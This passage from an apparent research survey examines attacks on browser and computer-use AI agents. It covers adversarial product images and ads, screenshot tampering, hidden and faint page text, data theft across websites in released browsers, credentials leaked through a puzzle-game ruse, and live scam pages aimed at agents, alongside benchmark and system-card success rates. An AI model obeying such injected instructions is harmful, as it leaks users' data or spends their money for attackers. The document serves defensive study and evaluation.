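They tested the images on 2,250 tasks, 1,710 on 13 public websites and the rest in a mock shop. On the public sites, they replaced the image only in their own browser. All six models were open and are old by current standards. They used only tasks that the agent had completed correctly without the attack by choosing a different item. With the altered image, agents clicked on the attacker's item 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. In full-length runs on the public sites with an agent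 called SeeAct, 86.9% of runs ended with the purchase, booking or choice of provider that the attacker wanted.

The image influenced which of several plausible options agents chose, but when the item was irrelevant to the request, they chose it only 1.8–3.0% of the time. The attack was also weaker for home services like babysitting, where photos are small and requests often depend on written details such as experience.

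Its biggest limitation is that it requires a copy of the model. Images made for one model worked 81–94% of the time on closely related models but only 4.5–24% of the time on models with a different architecture. The study didn't test the closed models behind leading commercial agents.

Two defenses weakened the attack but also made the agents less accurate on normal tasks. Adding strong random noise to every product image reduced the attack's success rate to 45.7%, but accuracy on normal tasks fell from 100% to 58.5%. In a separate test on shopping tasks, replacing short element labels such as "A" with random six-character codes reduced the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%. Accuracy on normal tasks fell to 15.9%, presumably because these models had trouble reproducing the codes.

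*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker, such as a merchant or advertiser, who controls only one region of a page. The region is about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of each screenshot used in the study. As with WebMirage, the attacker needs full access to the model beforehand. The attacker uses an image generator to redraw the region so that it still looks like an ordinary advertisement or product picture, and makes further small changes in its darkest parts, where people are least likely to notice them. These changes are meant to make the agent take a specific action. In one example, the user asks the agent to add a series to a watchlist, and the attacker wants it to click a button in an advertisement instead.

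Dai and colleagues tested the attack on 163 tasks with stored screenshots of real websites. The agent framework SeeAct first describes its next action in words and then matches the description to an element on the page. The attack succeeded at both stages in 70–97% of cases, depending on which of four small open models SeeAct used. It succeeded in 98.5% of cases with OpenClaw, another agent framework. Each image took about an hour to prepare. MIRAGE works from a fixed screenshot, so it might fail on a page that changes between visits. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that it requires access to the model, which limits its use against closed models.

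In a test of whether people would notice the attack, 30 participants saw a total of 300 pairs of screenshots, each with one MIRAGE image and one example of another attack, and chose which looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE 22 times. (The paper's text gives the number as 8, but the results in its table add up to 22.) Many of the alternatives were conspicuous, so this shows that MIRAGE is harder to spot than the other attacks, but not that people would find it normal on its own.

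### The visual confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that click on a screen. A visual confused deputy approves an action because it misperceives what it is clicking, so the element at the click's coordinates is not the one it intends to click.

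Liu and colleagues identify three causes. The first is ordinary grounding error, which can happen without an attacker. The second is a change on the screen between the screenshot and the click, such as when a banner loads late and pushes the "Book" button to where "Back" used to be. The third is tampering with the screenshot before it reaches the model.

In their demonstration, the researchers swapped the pictures of two buttons on a mock security dashboard, so that a click meant to acknowledge an alert would open the controls for resetting login credentials. This tampering requires control of the agent's own software, which a web page normally doesn't have. The researchers also didn't use a model, and instead clicked where a deceived model would have clicked.

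The Lisbon sign-in box falls outside this definition because the agent presses the button it means to press but is mistaken about where the button leads.

Liu and colleagues propose a guard that runs separately from the agent and checks every click before the harness carries it out. The guard compares a small picture of the click target with examples of permitted and restricted buttons, and the agent's stated reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. If either comparison indicates danger, the guard blocks the click. The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-center chip.

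The test used 260 real screenshots of professional software, each with one correct click and three simulated misclicks. The picture check alone caught 83.1% of the misclicks, and adding the reasoning check raised this to 87.4%. The guard also blocked 11.2% of the correct clicks. If these false alarms were independent, an agent would make ten correct clicks without interruption only about 30% of the time.

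The reasoning check is most useful when a button looks the same whether it is used for good or bad purposes. In 20 scenarios with plain gray buttons such as "Send", it caught every harmful action, while the picture check caught none. In another 13 scenarios, based on a test of harmful agent behavior, the guard blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six harmless ones. However, Liu and colleagues report that only one of the seven was a click on the wrong button. The guard stopped the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous.

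The guard also needs examples suited to each place it is used. When the researchers took the text examples from a different test, the reasoning check flagged every harmless instruction. They didn't test the guard against an attacker trying to fool it. The guard would probably let the hotel agent press "Continue" in the sign-in box, since the button looks harmless and the agent would sincerely explain that it was signing in to see prices.

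### Screenshot-only and hybrid agents compared

Both designs receive a screenshot, so they share most of these risks. The main difference in risk comes from text that a page contains but doesn't display.

| Content on the page | Screenshot-only agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible orders | Exposed | Exposed |
| Ordinary notice with a harmful button | Exposed, and can't see the link | Exposed, and sees the link only if the harness supplies it |
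| Faint text | Exposed | Exposed |
| Altered images | Exposed | Exposed |
| Text in the page's code that isn't on screen | Not exposed | Exposed if the harness supplies it |

About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of the page's code or server response that never appear on screen, so a screenshot-only agent would not encounter them. Hidden text can also reinforce a visible attack. The pop-ups in Zhang, Yu and Yang's 2024 study came with a hidden description, which the hybrid agents received as text. When the researchers left the description empty, the share of steps in which hybrid agents clicked the pop-ups fell from 91.8% to 68.1% on desktop tasks and from 62.1% to 42.9% on web tasks.

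Screenshot-only agents used to be partly protected because they were bad at clicking the right spot. When the pop-up told the agent to click "here" without giving coordinates, the screenshot-only agent clicked it in only 11.3% of steps, compared with 72.8% for the hybrid agent on the same desktop tasks. Current models are much better at locating targets, so this protection has probably largely disappeared.

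The test with ordinary-looking notices gives the fairest comparison of the hybrid and screenshot-only agents, because Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both. When the button led to a web page, the hybrid agent reached that page in every run and interacted with it in 84.7% of runs. The screenshot-only agent reached the page and interacted with it in 93.3% of runs. Overall, the two agents completed the attacker's action about equally often.

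Cao and colleagues report much larger differences, but in both directions. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, attacks on the mock Amazon site succeeded 31.7% of the time against an agent that worked from screenshots and 100% of the time against a hybrid agent. In the chat app, attacks succeeded 46.2% of the time against the screenshot agent and 16.7% against the hybrid. The two agents faced different test cases, and the screenshot agent had extra protection from Anthropic, so we can't tell from these results what difference the element list made.

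## How often injection succeeds against current models

Published success rates for prompt injection range from 0% to 100%, and VPI-Bench, by Cao and colleagues, reports both extremes. Claude Sonnet 3.5, working from screenshots, never completed the attacker's task when shown pop-ups on a copy of the BBC News site. Claude Sonnet 3.7, running as a hybrid agent, completed the attacker's task every time on a copy of Amazon.

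Both models are now old, and newer ones resist most pop-ups of this kind. But in a July 2026 test, stronger attacks succeeded on about 30% of attempts against two recent Claude models and less than 4% against two others. Comparing such figures requires knowing what counted as a success, who wrote the attacks and how many tries the attackers had.

### Attempted and completed attacks

Cao and colleagues report the share of attacks in which each agent started the attacker's task (attempted) and the share in which it achieved the whole goal (completed). Three language models classified each run on both measures from its record, and their majority label matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion. Each cell in the table gives the attempted rate, then the completed rate, averaged over three runs.

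| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Chat app | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5, screenshots | 5.6% / 4.4% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 1.1% / 0% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 46.2% / 44.9% |
| Sonnet 3.7, screenshots | 47.8% / 31.7% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
| Sonnet 3.7, hybrid | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 96.5% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 41.7% / 36.7% |
| GPT-5, hybrid | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 100% / 96.5% | 80.0% / 76.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |
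| GPT-4o, hybrid | 100% / 87.7% | 100% / 84.2% | 94.7% / 49.1% | 66.7% / 60.0% | 45.0% / 40.0% |

The study's headline rates, 51% for agents working from screenshots and 100% for hybrid agents, are the highest in each group. The 51% comes from the chat app, where the percentages are consistent with only 13 test cases run three times each (20 successes in 39 runs). The low rates on the BBC page may reflect the task more than the agents' caution, because summarizing the day's news doesn't involve private files and a pop-up is unusual on that site.

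GPT-4o attempted nearly all the attacks on the BBC page but completed about half. An attempted attack can fail because the agent lacks the skill or the tools to finish it. Cao and colleagues found that UI-TARS was susceptible to the injected instructions but not capable enough to carry them out. An incomplete attack can still do damage. If the attacker wants the agent to upload a file and then delete the original, and the agent only uploads it, the attack counts as a failure under the strict measure even though the attacker has the file.

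A low completion rate can therefore mean that the agent resisted or that it was incompetent. Resistance explains much of Sonnet 3.5's low rate. The model recognized the pop-up as an attack in 64.4% of the Booking.com cases, compared with 16.7% for Sonnet 3.7. On email, neither model recognized the attack in more than 16% of cases. Moving the malicious message from the start of the conversation or inbox to the end made attacks more successful against Sonnet 3.5 and less successful against Sonnet 3.7.

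In *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines websites with a full desktop, agents also often attempted the harmful task but lacked the skill to finish it. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites attack success rates from that benchmark of 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 60% for the more capable Sonnet 4.5. The two rates may come from different sets of cases, but they are consistent with the idea that agents better at the user's tasks are also better at finishing the attacker's. The choice of measure matters even more in the *WASP* benchmark (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). Its best-known figure, 58.3%, is the rate at which agents took an intermediate step toward the attacker's goal. They reached the goal between 0% and 17% of the time, depending on the model.

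### Old techniques against newer models

Saban tested whether published techniques still work on newer models. The benchmark, CUA-HandCrafted (June 2026), has eight mock sites, among them a bank, a shop and a staff portal where the agent must request time off. Its 56 attack texts appear in pop-ups, banners, help notes, hidden page text and altered form fields. Each contains a marker the harness can detect, such as a made-up employee number or the address of a fake site, and the harness records a success if the agent types the number or opens the address.

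Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted injection in all 140 runs on multi-step tasks. Both ran as hybrid agents, which receive a screenshot and a text description of the page. Forty of the runs used Saban's own versions of techniques from earlier papers, such as a polite request, a postscript in an email and a button that appears to be part of the task.

The count makes the agent look slightly more resistant to injection than it was. Saban's breakdown suggests that four of the 140 runs contained no attack. Saban also left out 18 runs on a banking task, and the attack succeeded in two of them. A banner told the agent that the task was already complete, and the agent stopped without reporting the balance. Saban dropped the task because the balance in the answer key no longer matched the one on the page. That fault affects whether the harness accepts a correct answer, but not whether the agent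 obeyed the banner, so there is a good case for counting both successes. The rate would then be about 1.3%.

Resistance to injection also means little if the agent can't do the user's task. GPT-5.4 completed none of its ten email tasks within the step limit. None of the 40 injection attempts with published techniques succeeded, but the agent finished the user's task in only 28 of them.

The resistance seems to come from the models' training rather than from warnings in the harness. Saban ran Sonnet 4.6 with four versions of its standing instructions, one of which included "Follow any instructions or notices you see on the page". The model still ignored the attacks in all 24 runs, though that is only about six per version. Older models did worse, but they were tested on easier attacks and shorter tasks. When the task was to read a single fact from a page, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o followed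 the injected instructions 6–7% of the time, almost always in response to a message that the task was done and they should stop.

Saban also reran a sample of VPI-Bench on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 25 cases for each model. Attacks in pop-ups drew an attempt in one of 30 cases. Attacks inside an email or chat message did so in five of 20. These are attempts, so the 100% attempted rates in the table above are the right comparison for the pop-ups, and the improvement there is enormous. (Saban gives the older Sonnet models' rates as 51–100%, but those are the highest rates for the two designs. The actual results go down to 0%.)

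For email and chat, progress is much less certain. Sonnet 4.6's three attempts all seem to have been in these 10 cases, an attempt rate of 30%. In the original study, Sonnet 3.7, as a hybrid agent, attempted 23.3% of the chat attacks and 41.7% of the email attacks. With so few cases, the newer model could be better or worse. In nearly all of the five email and chat cases, the agent went to a real file-sharing or email site and got stuck at the login page. No agent typed a password or key, but an attacker with a fake login page might have gotten further.

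### What the earlier papers leave unavailable

If the old techniques no longer work, the models may have improved, or Saban's versions may have been weaker than the originals. To find out how far anyone could check this, Saban audited six earlier papers to see whether the models tested were still available in April 2026 and whether the researchers had released the exact attack texts.

None of the papers had released all of its attack texts. Saban counts four that combine unreleased texts with a retired model, which would make their results impossible to repeat. In the audit, though, only *WASP* has a plain "no" for both text release and model availability. The others attacked several models, some still available, or released part of their material. The main point still holds, because a description of a technique isn't enough to recreate an attack whose success depends on the exact words.

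*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), one of the audited papers, uses reinforcement learning to train one language model to write attacks on another. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 72% against GPT-5 and 26% against Claude Sonnet 3.5. The method lets the attacking model drift away from ordinary language. Saban argues that the resulting odd texts get past safety training that covers natural-sounding attacks, and that hand-written texts fail because models have already seen many like them.

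Saban tried to test this with a simple automated attacker, which added random strings of 5 to 30 tokens to the hand-written texts. It had up to five tries on each of ten combinations of task and text per model. All 100 runs failed, at a total cost of about $10. Because the attacker received a signal only when an attack succeeded, it was in effect guessing throughout. The result rules out a very cheap attack but leaves open whether a trained attacker would beat Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Saban thinks the full version of the same attack system, which trains a model over many more tries, is the most likely to succeed.

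### Stronger attacks on Claude models

Anthropic has access to stronger attackers and tests its own models before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, reports a test of browser agents. The models ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can work in the user's browser, but without the product's usual safeguards. Professional red-teamers, who try to make systems misbehave, supplied the attacks for 129 scenarios that Anthropic had kept out of training. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario, and a program checked whether the injection had worked.

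The table gives the results for models that reason in writing before acting, which Anthropic calls thinking. A scenario counts as broken if at least one of the ten attempts succeeded.

| Model | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios | Share of scenarios broken | Share expected if all were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 62.8% | 97.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 55.0% | 97.1% |
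| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 8.5% | 31.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 7.0% | 8.9% |

Thinking didn't reliably reduce successful injections. In the browser, injections succeeded against Opus 4.8 more often with thinking than without it (31.5% vs. 17.8%), but in a test on coding tasks they succeeded less often with thinking (7.03% vs. 17.44%). Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Thinking had little effect for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the browser.

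Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always saw the attack. The 3.70% for Opus 5 is therefore the chance that an attack works once the agent has seen it, and doesn't measure how often agents encounter attacks.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose every scenario is equally hard to attack and each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

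1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt had an independent 3.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 31% of the time (1 − 0.963^10). At that rate, ten attempts would have succeeded in about 40 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5, but they succeeded in 11.

The formula overestimates the share of broken scenarios because the successes clustered. All the successful attacks on Opus 5 fell in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where on average more than four in ten attempts worked. The share of broken scenarios is the attacker's pass@10, and clustering affects it as it does for unreliable tasks. Suppose 100 scenarios have an average success rate of 4%. If the rate is 4% in all of them, ten attempts at each will break about 34. If it is 50% in eight and zero in the rest, they will break eight.

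The successful attacks on Sonnet 5 hardly clustered, with about 12 spread over nine scenarios, close to what the formula predicts. Attempts succeeded four times as often against Opus 5, but the number of scenarios with at least one success was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5. An attacker with only one chance would therefore much rather face Opus 5, while one who can keep trying would find almost as many vulnerable scenarios with either model.

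The clustering means that 3.70% is a poor description of any one user's risk. A user whose agent meets attacks like those in the 118 unbroken scenarios may be quite safe, though ten failures don't prove that an eleventh attempt would fail. In the other 11 scenarios, the risk is around 43% each time, so if the agent does the same chore on the same page twice, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 68%. The user can't tell which kind of page the agent is on.

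An attacker can look for weak spots in advance by subscribing to a commercial agent and testing attacks on their own account, where no victim will notice the failures. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is a fair objection to treating ten attempts on one person as realistic. But an attacker who finds a scenario in which the attack works 43% of the time can put it on a public page and expect it to work on roughly 430 of every 1,000 similar agents that see it. The attacker still has to guess the users' tasks and get past any safeguards in the product.

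The clustering is even stronger in Anthropic's test of agents that operate a desktop. An automated tool from the security company Gray Swan makes 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, improving its attacks as it goes. Against Opus 5 with thinking and without safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the tool would have succeeded in about nine of the 14.

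Attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded much more often when repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% within ten attempts, which is fairly close. Its prediction of 99% within 100 is far too high because only the hard targets remain by then.

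VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a graphical interface with thinking and without safeguards. The attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. The later desktop tests used 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 of 14, so the attack probably never succeeded in three scenarios. If every scenario had carried the same 17.8% chance on every attempt, 30 attempts would have broken nearly all of them.

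### Comparing developers

Anthropic's browser test covers only its own models. To compare models across developers, its July card uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built with model developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The benchmark follows a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. In 28 new scenarios, participants tried to make leading models leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. The organizers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. The tasks include coding, operating a computer and using software tools, so the results aren't specific to browsers.

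The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, released with more safeguards.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
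| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to work than 15 on Opus 5. Sol's successes also clustered. If attempts were independent, a 3.1% success rate would rise to 38% after 15 attempts, almost twice the actual rate.

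Anthropic ran this comparison and its own models did best, but the set-up didn't obviously favor them. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran with whatever protection their public services include. A more serious concern is that participants developed the attacks against particular models, and models similar to those targets may be more vulnerable to them. For this reason, Anthropic treats the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the targets, as not comparable.

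The attacks are also fixed, and Anthropic warns in the same card that a model can do well on known attacks and still fall for new ones. It had already stopped using an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models scored at or near the best possible result, so the benchmark no longer distinguished between them.

The comparison is from July 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Anthropic's newer models seem to have kept the gains. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Pogorelec's October article, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), describes an improvement in the small Haiku 5.5.

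### Why the rates differ so much

Anthropic's browser test provides the best evidence that the model affects how often injection succeeds, because all four models faced the same scenarios with the same harness and number of attempts. The success rate against Opus 5 was less than an eighth of the rate against its predecessor. General ability doesn't explain this, because injections succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5, which is at least as capable as Opus 5 overall, and the cheaper Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate. Specific training against injection is a more likely cause.

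Part of the improvement could also come from the age of the attacks. In its coding test, Anthropic developed the attacks on earlier models and then reused them on the new ones, which may have resisted partly because the attacks weren't tailored to them. Anthropic doesn't specify which models the red-teamers practiced on for the browser test. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, a new round of attacks on Opus 5 might have a success rate above 3.70%.

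The choice of scenarios and attacks can change how models rank. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts at nearly the same rate against Opus 4.8 (5.5%) and Sonnet 5 (5.9%), but in the browser test they succeeded 34 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 had, according to Anthropic, the best score yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark when the model was released, but it did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser test. On the desktop, 0.82% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 2.25% against Sonnet 5. A single number therefore can't describe a model's resistance to injection, and results from coding or desktop tasks don't reliably predict its resistance when browsing.

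Tests also get harder over time. Saban cites an earlier Anthropic browser test in which the attacker broke 49.36% of scenarios with Sonnet 4.5 and only 1.29% with Sonnet 4.6. In the July test, the attacker broke 62.8% of scenarios with Opus 4.8, a later model than Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 may be more vulnerable, but a gap that large suggests that the new scenarios and attacks are also much harder, so it would be a mistake to read the three figures as a trend.

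The wording of an attack has a large effect. In the 2024 pop-up study, an empty box drew almost no clicks. Saban's claim that automatically optimized wording explains most of the high published rates is harder to support, because attacks written entirely by a person also reached high rates in Saban's separate test on coding tasks. Saban hid harmful steps in skill files, which are instructions that a coding agent loads before it starts. One method, which buried data theft in a long checklist of ordinary steps, worked on Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 runs, while the other two methods failed in all 80. The method that worked best on GPT-5.4 succeeded 79% of the time.

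The same models that ignored hand-written attacks on web pages obeyed hand-written attacks in skill files. Saban attributes this to safety training that has focused much more on web pages than on skill files. The role of the file may also matter, because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file, whereas most text on a web page is there to be read. A browser agent is in a similar position when the user asks it to follow the steps on a page, for example to set up an account, so that kind of task is worth testing separately.

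An attacker with more time and feedback can find better wording, so the effects of effort and wording are difficult to separate. Saban spent about $10 on the automated attacker, while Anthropic used professionals and the tests of Opus 4.6 allowed 200 attempts. None of these studies tested the same model on the same scenarios with both a low-effort and a high-effort attacker, so they don't show how much the extra effort raises the success rate.

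Some changes to the harness affect attack success far more than others. Adding an element list to the screenshot made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' test of ordinary-looking notices. With the strongest set of safeguards turned on in Claude Cowork, however, attacks on Opus 4.8 in the same 129 scenarios succeeded on 0.08% of attempts instead of 31.5%.

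## Injection against released browsers and on live websites

Most of the tests in the previous section used research harnesses or products with their safeguards turned off. Researchers have also attacked browsers that anyone can download, and some of those browsers leaked test data. Security companies have found live web pages with instructions aimed at AI agents. Evidence that such a page has harmed someone through their browser agent is much harder to find.

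### Faint text in a Comet screenshot

The clearest visual attack on a released product involved Comet, Perplexity's browser. A Comet user can take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of the rival browser maker Brave hid instructions in an image as text too faint for a person to notice. When the user took a screenshot, Comet picked up the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model then followed the instructions using the browser's tools.

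Chaikin and Sahib suspect that a text-recognition program read the image first, but they couldn't check because Comet's code isn't public. The attack is visual either way, since the instructions reached Comet only as pixels. It also required the user to take a screenshot, whereas a browser agent takes one at every step.

Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. The post gives no version number, success rate or reply from Perplexity. It also describes an attack on Fellou, another AI browser, that used plainly visible text on a web page. The user only had to ask Fellou to open the page, because the browser immediately sent the page's content to its model. Brave had reported this attack to Fellou's makers in August.

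### How an agent carries data between websites

People can usually open an unfamiliar website safely while logged in to their bank in another tab because browsers enforce the same-origin rule. Under this rule, which dates from 1995, the browser stops code from one origin from reading or changing pages from another. An origin is roughly one website (strictly, a combination of protocol, domain name and port). The rule also covers frames, which are pages displayed inside other pages, so an advertisement in a frame on a webmail site can't read the emails around it.

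The rule doesn't restrict the user, who can copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. A browser agent acts in the user's place. The harness puts content from both sites into the model's input, and the model can type that content into any form it can reach. The browser treats this like a user reading one page and typing on another.

Suppose the advertisement on the webmail site contains an injection, and the user asks the agent to summarize the page. If the agent obeys the injection, it reads the emails and enters a summary into the advertiser's form. The browser has nothing to block because the advertiser's code never accesses the emails directly, so the only remaining protection is the agent's resistance to injection.

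A complete ban on carrying data between sites would also prevent useful work, because agents often have good reasons to use two sites at once. The hotel agent, for example, might need to fetch a confirmation code from the user's email.

### Seven browsers in early 2026

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested how far seven products let their agents cross this boundary. They used the latest stable versions on a Mac in late January and early February 2026.

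In one of their tests, an outer page said that Alice liked cats, and a frame from another site said that she liked horses. An agent that mentioned horses when asked about Alice's favorite animals had read the frame. Other pages tested whether agents would type into a form, first at the user's request and then on the page's instructions.

| Browser | Read frames from other sites | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
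|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Four products could therefore both read another site's data and send it somewhere. Copilot read other open tabs freely but couldn't type into a page, so it couldn't send data to an attacker that way.

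Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, the outer page obtained content from an embedded frame belonging to another site, and in the other, the frame obtained content from the outer page. The second version is more realistic because many sensitive sites block other pages from embedding them, while pages routinely embed advertisements.

All the pages belonged to the researchers, who deliberately kept the injection simple. The attack on Atlas is good evidence that nothing else in the product stopped the data from leaving once the agent obeyed, but it doesn't measure how often Atlas would obey a stranger's page. In the typing test, the user had even told the agent to do whatever the page specified. Gemini, Claude and Comet still refused, which counts in their favor, though only against a simple injection.

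Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome missed text further down in a frame from another site, apparently because they saw that frame only in a screenshot. A screenshot has no boundaries between origins, so an agent can read another site's data from it without access to that site's code. Both products also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots, so they must have had some access to the page's underlying data.

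Unlike the others, Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside a page, including in frames from other sites. In a demonstration, an instruction in a frame led it to alter the surrounding page, but only after the user approved the change.

An agent's memory can also carry data from one site to another without any injection. Near the end of the study, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, gathered from several pages the researchers had visited. The researchers warn that a fake bank site could plant a false phone number this way, and the agent might later give it to the user as the bank's real number, though they didn't test this.

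The researchers told all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete, working injection. Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond, according to the University of Washington. Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers. The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now. The results are from early 2026, and any of these products may behave differently today.

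### Six tools that gave away test credentials

A test by the browser-security company LayerX went further by getting agents to take login details from one site and give them to another. The user asked each agent to win a puzzle game on a web page. The game rewarded wrong answers, so the agent learned that ordinary rules didn't apply. The last step sent the agent to a private page on GitHub, a site for storing code, where the user was logged in. All six agents copied the credentials they found there, which were in a harmless test file, and gave them to the game.

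LayerX argues that the agents stopped applying their safety rules because they believed they were in a game. LayerX doesn't report how the same agents responded to the same request without a game, so the test doesn't isolate this cause. The attack used visible page content, but its effect came from the game's story rather than the page's appearance, so it could presumably also work on an agent that reads only the page's text.

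*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the findings on 24 June 2026, months after LayerX notified the vendors. The article gives no version numbers.

| Tool | Reported to vendor | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
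| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

LayerX also doesn't say how many attempts each tool needed. A demonstration requires only one success, so it is closer to pass@k than to an average success rate. The same caution applies to the University of Washington results, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a behavior if they saw it once and tried at least three times before recording one as absent.

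In January, the security firm Trail of Bits also demonstrated data theft in released agentic browsers (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026). It did not name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that published attacks on AI agents within ten days in July, with Claude for Chrome among the targets.

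### Live pages written for agents

All the attacks above were researchers' demonstrations. Around the start of July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, described two live campaigns.

The first was a payment scam. A website posed as documentation for a piece of programming software and used search-engine tricks to attract visitors. Hidden text told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 license, payable by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, which promoted similar websites.

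The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for AI models to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first in answers about DeBank.

Both injections put their instructions only in the page's code, which a screenshot-only agent doesn't receive, so neither was visual. But the payment site also displayed its fake license and payment options on the page to trick human programmers, and a screenshot-only agent could still have fallen for those.

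Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models made the payment: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama, Meta's open model. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site as genuine when the real one was available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it appeared alone. Zscaler calls these results evidence of "measurable real-world impact", but they come from a test agent without the safeguards of a commercial browser.

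Attackers also target other AI systems. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first live page it had seen that tried to get past an AI system for reviewing advertisements.

### How common such pages are

Pages with known injection phrases are rare, but they tend to stay up. Khodayari and colleagues searched an October 2025 crawl and found such phrases on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had the injection then.

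In the wider collection of 15,387 injections, 55% were meant to make the AI system produce garbage, such as random numbers. Only 13 were meant to extract data. Nine of those targeted the system's standing instructions, and four targeted other secrets.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to people, and the researchers confirmed only 236 as visible. A screenshot-only agent might read some of the others, because 2,397 used text with little or no contrast against the background. The study counts faint text, as in Brave's attack, together with text in exactly the background color, which wouldn't show up in a screenshot.

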